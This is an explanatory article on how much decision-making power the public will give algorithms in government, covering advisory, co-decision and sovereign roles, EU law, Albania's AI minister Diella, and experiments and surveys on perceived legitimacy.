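# Should an algorithm advise, share or make government decisions? What the public accepts and why

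## The three roles an algorithm can have in a government decision

Algorithmic government is the use of computer systems, including artificial intelligence (AI), to prepare or make decisions that public bodies are responsible for. Tax offices use such systems to pick returns for audit, welfare agencies to check claims, and parole boards to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. The systems range from those that give an official a number to those that send out the decision letter. Since the late 2010s, social scientists have run surveys and experiments to find out how much decision-making power citizens would give an algorithm. Their results are hard to compare without knowing which arrangement the respondents had in mind.

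Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury applies for a disability benefit. The agency has her medical reports, her work history and an algorithm trained on thousands of earlier claims.

In an *advisory role*, the algorithm recommends a decision and a human makes it. The program estimates that the worker has a 62 percent chance of qualifying and recommends approval. A caseworker also reads the file, then signs the approval or, if he thinks the program has missed something, writes a different decision.

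In a *co-decision role*, the algorithm and a human share the power to decide. The agency might let the program approve or refuse the claim and give the caseworker ten days to overturn the result. A refusal then stands unless someone objects, whereas in the advisory role someone had to write it. The agency could also pay only when the program and the caseworker agree, or count the program's score as a fixed share of the total points.

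In a *sovereign role*, the algorithm makes the final decision without a human. If it refuses the worker, the caseworker who answers her call can explain the refusal but cannot change it.

The three roles differ in who has the final say, meaning the power to settle the decision, including the power to reject what the algorithm proposes. The caseworker uses this power on every claim when the algorithm advises, only on the claims where he chooses to step in when they share the decision, and on none when the algorithm decides. As the algorithm's role grows, the worker who filed the claim also loses a person she could persuade.

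The term "sovereign" is narrower than it sounds. Parliament still writes the eligibility rules, engineers still choose the data, and a minister can still scrap the program. The role also doesn't depend on how capable the system is. A fifty-line script that compares incomes with a threshold and mails out refusals has a sovereign role, while the most capable language model has an advisory one if it only drafts notes for a caseworker. If a refused applicant can appeal to an official who has the power to grant the benefit, the arrangement moves back towards co-decision. A two-sentence survey description can easily omit whether such an appeal exists, leaving respondents to make their own assumptions.

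### Levels of automation

The roles are regions on a longer scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew up the best-known version in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. Their ten levels fit the benefit claim fairly well:

| Level | Sheridan and Verplank's division of work | In the benefit office | Role |
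|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job up to execution | The caseworker decides and the computer prints the letter | None |
| 2 | The computer helps to work out the options | The program lists benefits the worker might qualify for | Advisory |
| 3 | The computer also suggests an option, which the human need not follow | The program recommends one of them | Advisory |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out | The program drafts the decision and the caseworker sends it or writes another | Advisory |
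| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The letter goes out once the caseworker clicks "approve" | Border of advisory and co-decision |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it | The letter goes out after ten days unless the caseworker stops it | Co-decision |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards | The caseworker receives a list of yesterday's decisions | Sovereign, unless the caseworker can reverse them |
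| 8 | The computer reports only if the human asks | The caseworker must look the decision up | Sovereign |
| 9 | The computer determines whether to report | The program flags only some decisions | Sovereign |
| 10 | The computer also determines whether to do the job at all | The program picks whose benefit to reassess, and reassesses it | Sovereign |

Level 5 is awkward because a human formally decides every claim, but a caseworker who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day may have little real say in the decisions. The scale also leaves out the claimant, because Sheridan and Verplank had one operator and one vehicle in mind.

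A shorter list of terms has since become common. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025), a survey study of the Swiss public, also treats human control as a spectrum and distinguishes two arrangements in the middle of it. With a *human in the loop*, no decision takes effect until a human has made or approved it. With a *human on the loop*, the algorithm decides while a human watches and can step in. The difference is clearest when the official does nothing, since the worker's claim then waits under the first arrangement but the algorithm's answer takes effect under the second.

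A human in the loop may share the decision with an algorithm rather than just take its advice. If an agency pays only when a program and a caseworker agree, for example, the program can block the payment, which makes this a co-decision. Researchers often call all such mixtures "hybrid" decisions. The term covers politicians who choose among an algorithm's proposals as well as algorithms whose rulings an official can overturn. The final say works differently in these two cases, so a finding about "hybrid" decisions means little unless we know which mix the respondents read about.

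### What the law requires

European law draws its main line close to the sovereign role. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions. The most important one for a welfare agency is that a national parliament or the EU can authorise such decisions by law, provided the law also lays down suitable safeguards. (Parole falls under a separate directive for police and criminal justice, which has a similar rule.)

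Article 22 can still apply to an agency when a person makes the final decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores and sells them to banks. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. By that reasoning, a benefit algorithm that officially only advises caseworkers could fall under Article 22 if they hardly ever depart from its advice.

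Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. The article does not require a human to approve each decision, so an agency could comply with a human on the loop. News reports sometimes describe the rule as stricter than it is. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), for instance, a human decision-maker must sign off every algorithm that influences public administration in the EU.

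Article 14 of the AI Act was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as benefit algorithms, from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed this to 2 December 2027, and AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gives the same date. For high-risk systems inside products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. In December 2026, Article 22 of the GDPR therefore protects the warehouse worker, but Article 14 does not yet apply.

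### Albania's AI minister

A title can make a system seem far more powerful than it is. On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new minister for artificial intelligence to oversee public procurement. The minister, Diella, was a computer-generated woman in Albanian folk dress, according to the EU's institute for security studies (EUISS, 2025). An AI system that held a ministerial post and awarded public contracts would clearly have a sovereign role.

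The decree by which President Bajram Begaj approved the cabinet on 15 September did not list Diella as a member, DW reported. It made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. Three days after the decree, Diella told parliament in a video address that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them", according to Semini (2025), in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*.

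The Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes a plan in which Diella would help draft terms of reference, propose eligibility criteria and price limits, and check that bidders' documents are complete. A human procurement expert would review its recommendations at each stage before they became official, so Diella's role would be advisory. In October 2025 DW saw no evidence that Diella had a real part in making decisions. It was still giving simple answers to users of the government's online portal, and Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT specialist, called it "just a chatbot".

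A year later, Diella still held the title of minister. The state agency for the information society had built the original chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). By September 2026 that agency was itself under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Rama defended the project before the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September. He presented Diella as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to *Rama* (2026) in the Kosovan newspaper Zëri.

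It is harder to establish whether any algorithm is now used in Albanian tenders. In an undated Media and Information Agency notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, says the goal is to use AI in procurement in the autumn of the following year. The notice does not mention Diella. This evidence suggests that Diella has a minister's title but at most an adviser's role. People who answer a survey question about "an AI minister" may well be judging the title rather than the role.

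### Perceived legitimacy

The studies measure *perceived legitimacy*, which is how far people regard a way of making decisions as proper and deserving of support. They seldom examine whether it is lawful. Most people can consider a benefits algorithm improper even when it is accurate and lawful, and people can like an arrangement that makes many errors.

Political scientists divide legitimacy by its source. Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), separated *input legitimacy*, which comes from citizens' influence, from *output legitimacy*, which comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt later added *throughput legitimacy*, which comes from a fair process between the two. Researchers measure each type by asking respondents to rate statements, usually from 1 to 5. The statements might cover whether people like the respondent could influence the decision (input), whether the process was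 fair and appropriate (throughput), and whether the decision will reach its goals and the respondent accepts the result (output).

The division matters because changing an algorithm's role can raise one kind of legitimacy and lower another. Suppose the sovereign version of the benefit algorithm pays rightful claims within a day and makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did. Its output legitimacy might rise. But the worker who wants to know why the program refused her would still find the process worse, and voters might feel they have less control over the agency than before.

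Many studies use simpler measures, such as trust, fairness or acceptance. These are not interchangeable, because a person can trust an algorithm to be accurate and still object to it making the decision. Baumann and colleagues measure acceptance and treat trust as something that can lead to it.

### Four ways to study the question

In a *vignette experiment*, each respondent reads one randomly assigned version of a short case description. One group reads that the caseworker decides with the program's advice, another that the program decides alone. Since only chance separates the groups, any difference in their answers beyond sampling noise must come from the texts. If the first group rates the process at 3.6 out of 5 on average and the second at 3.1, the effect of changing the text is −0.5. (These figures, like the others in the examples below, are invented.) The design is good at showing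 causes, but weaker at showing what a rating of 3.1 means in practice, including whether people with that opinion would put up with the system or protest against it. The texts can also differ in ways the author didn't intend. Readers who learn that no human is involved may assume that the agency is short of money, and rate the process lower for that reason.

A *conjoint experiment* measures how people weigh one feature against another. Respondents see two benefit offices side by side and choose one. The offices differ in several features, such as the algorithm's role, the error rate and the waiting time, and a computer sets each feature at random. Researchers use many such choices to calculate what Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) named the average marginal component effect, which is how much the chance of being chosen changes, on average, when one feature changes and the others vary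 at random. If removing the caseworker's final say lowers an office's chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points, and halving the error rate raises it by 8, then the better accuracy does not make up for the lost final say. But respondents have to choose one of the two offices, so they may pick one that they would reject if they could.

Pollsters can also ask people to choose from the full range of roles. Baumann and colleagues offered four levels: human-only decisions, human decisions with AI assistance, AI decisions with possible human intervention, and fully autonomous AI decisions. They surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, and 1,488 in July and August 2023, after it. Because the levels are ordered, the answers can be used to calculate *cumulative acceptance*, the share of people who accept at least a given amount of power for the algorithm.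 For any level, this is the share who chose it plus the shares who chose each higher level. Suppose that 20, 45, 25 and 10 percent choose the four levels, in order from least algorithmic power to most. Then 80 percent accept at least AI assistance, 35 percent accept at least AI decisions with possible human intervention, and 10 percent accept full autonomy.

The sum is valid only if anyone who picks a higher level would also accept the lower ones. That seems reasonable for most people, but it fails for someone who thinks an algorithm should either make the decision itself or stay out of it. Ordered questions show what share of the public chooses each level. Politicians find these figures easy to use, and repeating the questions shows change over time. The answers alone do not show what causes people's choices.

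The remaining method asks respondents to divide 100 percent of the decision between the algorithm and the humans. This identifies people who want the algorithm to have some influence but less than half, who would be counted as opponents if they had to choose between "human" and "algorithm". However, an average can hide disagreement. The mean share for the algorithm can be 30 percent because everyone chose 30, or because half chose 0 and half chose 60.

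It is also unclear how a decision would be made if the program had a weight of 30 percent. If the caseworker and the program each vote yes or no on the benefit, the caseworker's 70 percent wins every disagreement. If each gives a score out of 100 and the agency pays when the weighted average is at least 50, the program can change the outcome. A caseworker's 40 and a program's 80 combine to 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 52, so the applicant gets a benefit that the caseworker would have refused. A respondent who answers "30 percent" may have either arrangement in mind, or neither.

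## Experiments that change who decides

If the algorithm's role matters to citizens, their ratings of a decision should change when only the role changes. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) tested this on the EU's annual budget, then worth about €160 billion. Between 8 and 22 April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer panel read a text of about 250 words on how the EU settles its budget, with a pie chart of where the money goes. Everyone saw the same chart, but each respondent was randomly assigned one of three versions of the closing paragraph, which described who decides.

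In the *politicians alone* version, the European Commission drafts the budget, and the member states' governments and the European Parliament debate, negotiate and, if necessary, change it. This is close to how the EU works. In the *hybrid* version, an AI at the European Court of Auditors, the EU's audit office, uses all the data available to the EU to calculate the "optimal" division of the money within a few hours. The politicians then debate and change this proposal, so the AI has an advisory role. In the *AI alone* version, the AI makes the same calculation, but the politicians don't debate it. The Court of Auditors checks the result, and the president of the Commission and the budget commissioner sign it.

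Respondents then rated citizens' influence (input), the fairness of the process (throughput) and its results (output) on scales from 1 to 5. Starke and Lünich split output legitimacy into two scores, one for whether respondents thought the process would achieve aims such as better transport links and a cleaner environment (goal attainment), and one for whether they approved of the decision itself.

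| Measure | Hybrid compared with politicians alone | AI alone compared with politicians alone | AI alone compared with hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.26 | −0.49 | −0.23 |
| Throughput | −0.07 (not detectable) | −0.35 | −0.28 |
| Goal attainment | −0.08 (not detectable) | −0.22 | −0.14 (not detectable) |
| Approval of the decision | +0.03 (not detectable) | −0.35 | −0.37 |

AI alone scored lower than politicians alone on every measure. The hybrid, in which an AI drafts the budget and politicians can rewrite it, scored lower only on input. Input fell by about a quarter of a point from politicians alone to the hybrid, and by about the same amount from the hybrid to AI alone. Approval fell only at the second step, when politicians could no longer rewrite the draft.

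Starke and Lünich make some slips in their paper's running text. They write that AI alone trails the hybrid by 0.014 on goal attainment, but the group averages are 3.15 and 3.29, a gap of 0.14. They put the approval gap between the hybrid and politicians alone at 0.25, but their table gives 0.025. On throughput, they count as supported the prediction that politicians alone would beat the hybrid, and as rejected the prediction that the hybrid would beat AI alone, but by their own numbers it should be the reverse.

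The results for output surprised them. Before collecting the data, they had registered a prediction that AI alone would score higher than politicians on goal attainment and approval, since people often think of computers as accurate and objective. The text even described the AI's budget as optimal. The pie chart never changed, so respondents rated the same budget lower when they believed a machine had decided it. The experiment did not test whether better results could make up for the loss of human control, because respondents had no evidence that the AI's budget was any better.

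The sample was also unusual. The panel consists of unpaid volunteers who take part out of interest, 59 percent of the respondents had a tertiary education, and about one in five of the people invited ended up in the sample. Random assignment makes the three groups comparable with each other but not representative of the German public. The respondents also answered more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

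The groups had about 190 people each, and the significance tests that Starke and Lünich report imply a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points either way. The hybrid could therefore have lowered scores for throughput or goal attainment by a quarter of a point without the experiment detecting it.

### How alone was the AI?

Two further questions checked how respondents had understood the text. One asked how automated the process was, and the average ratings were 2.11 for politicians alone, 4.16 for the hybrid and 4.52 for AI alone. The hybrid's rating was 85 percent of the way from politicians alone to AI alone, yet respondents found it about as fair as politicians alone and approved of its budget about as much. A dislike of automation as such does not easily explain this pattern. A better explanation is that respondents care whether politicians can change the result, which they can in the hybrid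 but not in the AI alone version.

In the other question, respondents rated how much of a role politicians played, and the averages were 4.45 for politicians alone, 3.41 for the hybrid and 2.63 for AI alone. The last score is not far below the middle of the scale, which is odd for a process that supposedly excludes politicians. The wording probably explains it. The Commission's president, a politician, has to sign the budget, and respondents could reasonably suppose that the president can also refuse to. That would put the process at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts once a human approves, rather than at a level where the algorithm has a sovereign role. If respondents did read the signature as a veto, the experiment understates what people would lose if an algorithm really had the final say.

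Other details of the wording could have the opposite effect. The AI alone version adds an AI but also removes the Parliament, the governments and the debate, so the loss of 0.49 combines the effects of both changes. A budget drafted by human auditors and signed by the Commission's president without a vote would presumably have scored badly on input too, but no group read about such a process. A smaller problem affects the hybrid's loss of 0.26. The politicians alone text calls the European Parliament "democratically elected" and the hybrid text does not, and those two words bear directly on questions about citizens' influence.

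Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, described the sovereign role more clearly by telling participants that no human could override the computer. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. They were presenting the project by spring 2021 and released a discussion paper in 2022, so these answers also predate ChatGPT.

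Each participant read about one of four arrangements in three settings: predicting where in a city violent crime will occur, admitting pupils to a school, and matching refugees with towns where they are likely to find work. In the first arrangement a human decided alone, and in the second a computer did. In the third, a human received the computer's prediction but always did a full analysis as well. In the fourth, the human usually followed the computer's prediction and only sometimes looked into the case. The human kept the final say in both mixed arrangements, so the computer's role was formally advisory. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

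| Setting | Human alone | Human always does own analysis | Human usually follows the computer | Computer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |
| Policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugees | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |

The computer alone came last again, but only 0.25 points behind the human alone. A seven-point scale has six steps and a five-point scale has four, so this gap equals about 0.17 points on the German scale. That is half of what AI alone lost on throughput in the EU experiment, even though Hermstrüwer and Langenbach described a stricter form of machine rule. Perhaps people mind less when an algorithm replaces an official than when it replaces a parliament, or perhaps American gig workers are more relaxed about computers than German volunteers. The two experiments differ in too many ways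 to tell which differences matter.

In the policing row, the gap between human and computer vanishes. The computer's score is only slightly lower than in the other settings (4.50 against about 4.70), but the human's score is much lower (4.51 against 5.00 and 5.15). So how far the score falls when an algorithm replaces officials depends on how people regard those officials. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that the murder of George Floyd in 2020 and other abuses had reduced trust in the police, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The comparison in the school setting may favour the humans, since a whole admissions board decides there instead of one officer.

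Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants how accurate each procedure would be. Participants expected about the same accuracy from the computer alone (4.83 out of 7) as from the human alone (4.90), but still rated the computer less fair. The gap in perceived fairness stayed about as large after controlling for perceived accuracy, so fear of mistakes does not seem to be the main reason for it. However, participants rated accuracy after reading about the procedure and rating its fairness, so a general liking or disliking may have coloured both answers.

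Approval usually falls when an algorithm decides alone, but in some experiments people have viewed algorithms more favorably than human decision-makers. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite Araujo and colleagues (2020), whose respondents judged algorithmic decisions fairer than human ones when the consequences were severe, and Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020), whose German students preferred an algorithm to a university admissions committee.

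### Does advice alone lower approval?

The EU experiment suggests that a government with an AI adviser loses some input legitimacy and little else. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) returned to the question with a larger, more representative sample and a less far-fetched decision, where to build wind turbines. It surveyed 1,205 Germans between 22 July and 3 August 2022, with quotas for age, gender and education. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made the decision urgent, and German researchers were already testing AI tools for finding sites.

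In both versions, officials at a regional authority approve the sites, so the AI never decides alone. In the hybrid version, an AI proposes the sites, using technical and geographical data as well as figures on local acceptance and demographics. In the human version, a citizens' council selects the areas first.

The hybrid scored 0.23 points lower on input, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.34. On the other three measures, the two versions differed by at most 0.06 points. The larger sample makes these null results much firmer than those of 2019. The intervals rule out a loss of more than about 0.1 points on throughput or goal attainment and more than 0.17 on approval.

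The 0.23 is close to the 0.26 from the EU experiment, but it doesn't isolate the effect of an AI adviser on input legitimacy, because the two versions Lünich and colleagues compared differ both in whether an AI takes part and in whether residents do. Residents take part through a citizens' council, a group that meets, discusses a question and makes a recommendation. The input questions asked whether people like the respondent could influence the process and contribute their opinions, which is what a council is for. Replacing the council with a planning consultant and a paper map would probably have lowered the input score too. Since AI involvement and resident participation always change together in this experiment, no statistical adjustment can separate their effects.

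To isolate the AI's effect, Lünich and colleagues would have needed at least one more version, such as one in which officials choose the areas by hand. Ideally they would have tested four: a council and an AI, only a council, only an AI, and neither. They acknowledge this and present their result as a comparison of two realistic arrangements. They expect that the gap might be smaller if the hybrid were compared with ordinary planning procedures, which rarely include a council.

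The council also makes the null results harder to interpret. It may have made the human version seem fairer than ordinary planning, in which case matching it would be a good result for AI advice. But respondents may also have rated the two versions similarly because they barely noticed the difference, whatever they thought of AI. When asked how large a part technical applications played, they gave the hybrid about 3.6 and the council version about 3.2. In the EU experiment, answers to a similar question about automation differed by two full points between the hybrid and politicians alone.

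The hybrid for wind turbines scored about 2.8 on input legitimacy, while EU politicians acting without any AI had scored 1.9. The comparison is loose because the samples and the decisions differ, but it suggests that the kind of decision and the visible presence of citizens can matter more for input legitimacy than whether an algorithm gives advice.

To test whether people accept more from an AI when national security is at stake, Lünich and colleagues also had half the respondents in each group read a statement by Robert Habeck, then Germany's economics minister, describing energy as a weapon. The statement made security seem about 0.6 points more important to the decision but had no detectable effect on the gap between the versions. But the study took place during the summer of the gas crisis, and respondents who didn't read the statement had probably heard similar ones on the news. Prior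 attitudes mattered more than the statement. Respondents who trusted AI gave higher ratings in general, and on fairness and approval this link was stronger for the hybrid version than for the council version.

In the American experiment, a computer's advice sometimes raised approval. The human who always did a full analysis scored 0.31 points higher with a computer's prediction than without one, partly because participants expected the combination to be more accurate. The exception was school admissions, where officials who usually followed the computer scored 0.29 points lower than officials who worked without one. This is one of the clearer cases in which an algorithm that only advises lowers approval, although here its advice usually determined the decision.

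Research on courts gives a more favourable picture. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration, with 7,651 participants in total. The decision was made by an algorithm, a human, or a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. The first experiment took place before mid-September 2025, when the Tinbergen Institute (2025), a Dutch economics research institute, hosted a talk on its results. Participants thought the algorithm was less fair than the human judge, but the gap disappeared when a human kept the final authority, even if the human hardly scrutinised the recommendation. Among Black liberals, however, the gap only narrowed. They still thought a court with an algorithmic adviser was less fair than one without, so an average for the whole sample can hide a group that objects to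 the advice itself.

*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found the same ranking among 264 people. Participants rated an AI judge's decision as less fair, both in its procedure and in how it treated the people concerned, and saw little difference between a human judge and a human working with an AI. But with about 88 people in each of three groups, an experiment would often miss lower ratings for the hybrid, even if the drop were as large as those Starke and Lünich found for AI alone. The study is therefore better evidence that AI judges reduce perceived fairness than that AI advice leaves it unchanged.

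Older findings on advice are mixed. Simmons (2018, cited in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach) asked 600 people about bail decisions and found no difference in perceived fairness between judges with and without a computer program. Newman and colleagues (2020, cited in Lünich and colleagues) found that people rated purely human decisions as fairer than hybrid ones. That study covered personnel decisions at companies, where the person affected has no vote and often no right of appeal.

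In a Hungarian experiment reported in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, Orbán and Stefkovics (2025) divided 2,100 people into two groups and described decisions in medicine, hiring, transport and financial investment, with either a human or an AI system involved. Trust was lower in the AI group for everything except investment. The experiment cannot show whether AI support alone reduces trust, because it had only one AI group, and Orbán and Stefkovics describe that group's decisions in one place as "supported" by automated decision-making and in another as "made by" it. None of the four decisions is clearly a government's.

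*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), an experiment on taxes, welfare and bail, has a similar limit. It compares a human process with several descriptions of AI use that differ in the benefits and risks they mention. It does not compare an AI that advises with one that decides alone, so it cannot show how far approval falls between those two roles.

### Is the fall steep?

When AI decided alone in the EU experiment, ratings fell by between a fifth of a point and half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Few people use the whole scale, so it is fairer to compare these drops with how much respondents differ among themselves than with the length of the scale. The usual measure of these differences is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. In the EU experiment it ranged from 0.85 to 1.05 points. For the American experiment, the figures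 below use 1.55, the value that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assume in their calculations.

| Experiment and measure | Fieldwork | Fall from humans alone to algorithm alone | Share of the scale's length | Fall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starke and Lünich, input | April 2019 | 0.49 (scale 1–5) | 12% | 0.58 |
| Starke and Lünich, throughput | April 2019 | 0.35 (scale 1–5) | 9% | 0.35 |
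| Starke and Lünich, goal attainment | April 2019 | 0.22 (scale 1–5) | 6% | 0.25 |
| Starke and Lünich, approval | April 2019 | 0.35 (scale 1–5) | 9% | 0.33 |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, fairness in school admissions | 2022 or earlier | 0.45 (scale 1–7) | 8% | 0.29 |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, fairness in all settings | 2022 or earlier | 0.25 (scale 1–7) | 4% | 0.16 |

Psychologists often follow the statistician Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb that 0.2 standard deviations is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Only the fall in input legitimacy reaches "medium". Suppose one person is drawn at random from those who read about politicians alone and another from those who read about AI alone. If ratings follow a bell curve, the 0.35 difference in throughput legitimacy means that the first person's rating would be higher in about 60 out of 100 such pairs, compared with 50 if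 there were no effect.

The word "steep" fits the drop in input better, though the standard deviation doesn't show why. EU politicians scored only 1.90 on a scale that starts at 1. A score could be at most 0.90 points lower than that, and AI alone scored 0.49 lower. The scale may also have hidden part of the effect, because people who already felt they had no influence could not give a lower answer.

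A modest fall in approval can also matter a great deal if it takes the average below the scale's midpoint. In the EU experiment, the overall average for approval implies a score of about 3.1 for politicians alone and 2.7 for AI alone, on either side of the midpoint. If the answers followed a bell curve, the share of people who approve would drop from about 53 to 40 percent, turning a majority into a minority. In the American experiment, even the computer alone scored well above the midpoint. The same calculation there gives a drop from about 72 to 66 percent, which still leaves a clear majority.

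These calculations are rough, and the estimates behind them are uncertain. With a margin of error of about 0.2, a fall of 0.35 could be as small as 0.15 or as large as 0.55. Overall, in the random-assignment studies, handing over the final say had a small to moderate effect, which was largest for citizens' sense of influence and absent in one setting, so "steep" is too strong a word.

Polls tend to give a starker impression. Lünich and colleagues, whose respondents found an AI-assisted process as fair as a human one, cite a German survey published in 2023 in which only about 15 percent favoured the use of AI in political decisions. Part of the contrast may arise because the experiments report averages rather than shares, and a small shift in the average can mean that many people change their answer between yes and no. Each respondent in the German and American experiments also judged a single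 arrangement, without being offered a human alternative. Someone who rates an algorithm's decision as fairly acceptable may still choose the human when offered both.

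## Surveys that ask people to choose the algorithm's role

Acceptance fell much more in surveys where people picked one of several arrangements than it did in the experiments. Baumann and colleagues ran the most detailed of these surveys, questioning about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and roughly as many in summer 2023.

Respondents first read a definition of AI as software that learns from data and can then make decisions or predictions, as in Alexa, self-driving cars or facial recognition. The researchers asked them to disregard film machines such as HAL 9000. They then considered seven decisions: spotting fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, inviting a job applicant to an interview, stopping a therapy and releasing a prisoner. For each decision, they chose one of four answers as the "optimal" way to make it, or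 said they didn't know. The percentages below are averages over the seven decisions.

| Answer | What the respondent endorses | Role of the AI | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | Only a human decides, without AI | None | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| AI-assisted human decision | A human decides, and an AI advises on the best decision | Advisory | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI decision with human oversight | An AI decides, but a human always checks and steps in if necessary | Co-decision | 30.0% | 26.1% |
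| AI only | An AI decides independently and automatically | Sovereign | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| Don't know | | | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Cumulative acceptance is the running total of these shares, starting with the answer that gives the AI the most power. In 2023, 6.7 percent chose AI alone. Adding the 26.1 percent who chose an AI decision with human oversight brings the total to about 33 percent, and adding the 40.6 percent who chose AI advice brings it to about 73 percent.

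| The respondent accepts at least | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice | 80% | 73% |
| An AI decision under human oversight | 38% | 33% |
| AI alone | 8% | 7% |

Acceptance falls by about 41 points between AI advice and a supervised AI decision because 41 percent of respondents chose advice as the largest role they would accept. The drop at each step is the share of respondents who chose the role just before it as their limit.

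The sums assume that anyone who accepts more power for the AI would also accept less. Few people chose AI alone, so exceptions among them can't change the totals much. If all of them rejected any human involvement, 67 percent instead of 73 would accept advice, and 26 percent instead of 33 would accept a supervised AI decision. The total for advice would fall further if many people who chose a supervised AI decision thought mere advice was pointless, though that seems an unusual view.

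The 33 percent more likely understates how many people would tolerate this much AI power, because the question asked which arrangement was best, and people can tolerate arrangements that they don't think best. A woman who prefers a human decision with AI advice might also accept an AI decision that a human checks, but she is counted as rejecting it. The 33 percent is better understood as the share whose preferred arrangement gives the AI at least that much power.

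The third answer also calls for strict oversight, saying that a human "should always check the decision". The 33 percent therefore does not show support for an agency that lets a program refuse benefit claims and has an official check one in a hundred.

Between the two surveys, the share of respondents who wanted no AI at all rose by more than seven percentage points, while the share who wanted AI alone hardly changed. Baumann and colleagues link the change to the boom in generative AI that followed the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. By summer 2023, 96 percent of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45 percent had tried it. The timing fits, but the boom reached all of Switzerland at once, so there is no comparison group that would help separate its effect from that of anything else that happened in the 17 months between the surveys.

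### Releasing prisoners

Of the seven decisions Swiss respondents were asked about, only releasing a prisoner is clearly an act of the state. The average over all seven makes people look more willing to involve an AI than they are in that case. Respondents most wanted human control over prisoner release, hiring and the two medical decisions, and in 2023 about 40 percent wanted only humans to make these decisions. With answers scored from 1 ("AI only") to 4 ("human only"), the average that year was about 2.9 for all seven decisions but only 2.6 for insurance premiums.

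That leaves about 60 percent who would accept at least AI advice on releasing a prisoner, compared with 73 percent across the seven decisions. Both mixed answers lost support between 2022 and 2023. In 2023, French speakers also rated an AI decision on prisoner release 0.29 points less acceptable than German speakers did, on a separate five-point scale. The difference in 2022 was 0.06 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

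More recent American figures show less acceptance. The National AI Opinion Monitor, led by researchers at Rutgers University in New Jersey, surveyed 5,154 US adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. It used quotas and weights to match the population, but did not draw a random sample. According to the university's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for medical treatment. More would let AI assist, with 26 percent accepting this for parole decisions and 34 percent for hiring. Depending on the decision, between 45 and 54 percent wanted no AI at all.

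Nearly three-quarters of these respondents (72 percent) had used at least one major AI tool, up from half in November 2024, and 46 percent expressed confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Evidently, many people who have some confidence in AI would still not let it decide about parole by itself. Wider use does not seem to have made many more people want AI to decide alone. In Rutgers University's *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey*, based on the same monitor's fieldwork in July and August 2025, 7 to 9 percent of 1,728 New Jersey residents wanted AI to make the final decision in the same five areas. These figures are close to the national ones, though they cover only one state.

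The parole figures add up to only 90 percent, even if 54 percent chose no AI and 10 percent chose an unsupervised AI decision. At least one respondent in ten must have given some other answer, but the university's announcement does not list the options. If these people said "don't know", no more than 36 percent accept any AI in parole decisions. If they chose a supervised AI decision, the share is higher, possibly as high as 55 percent.

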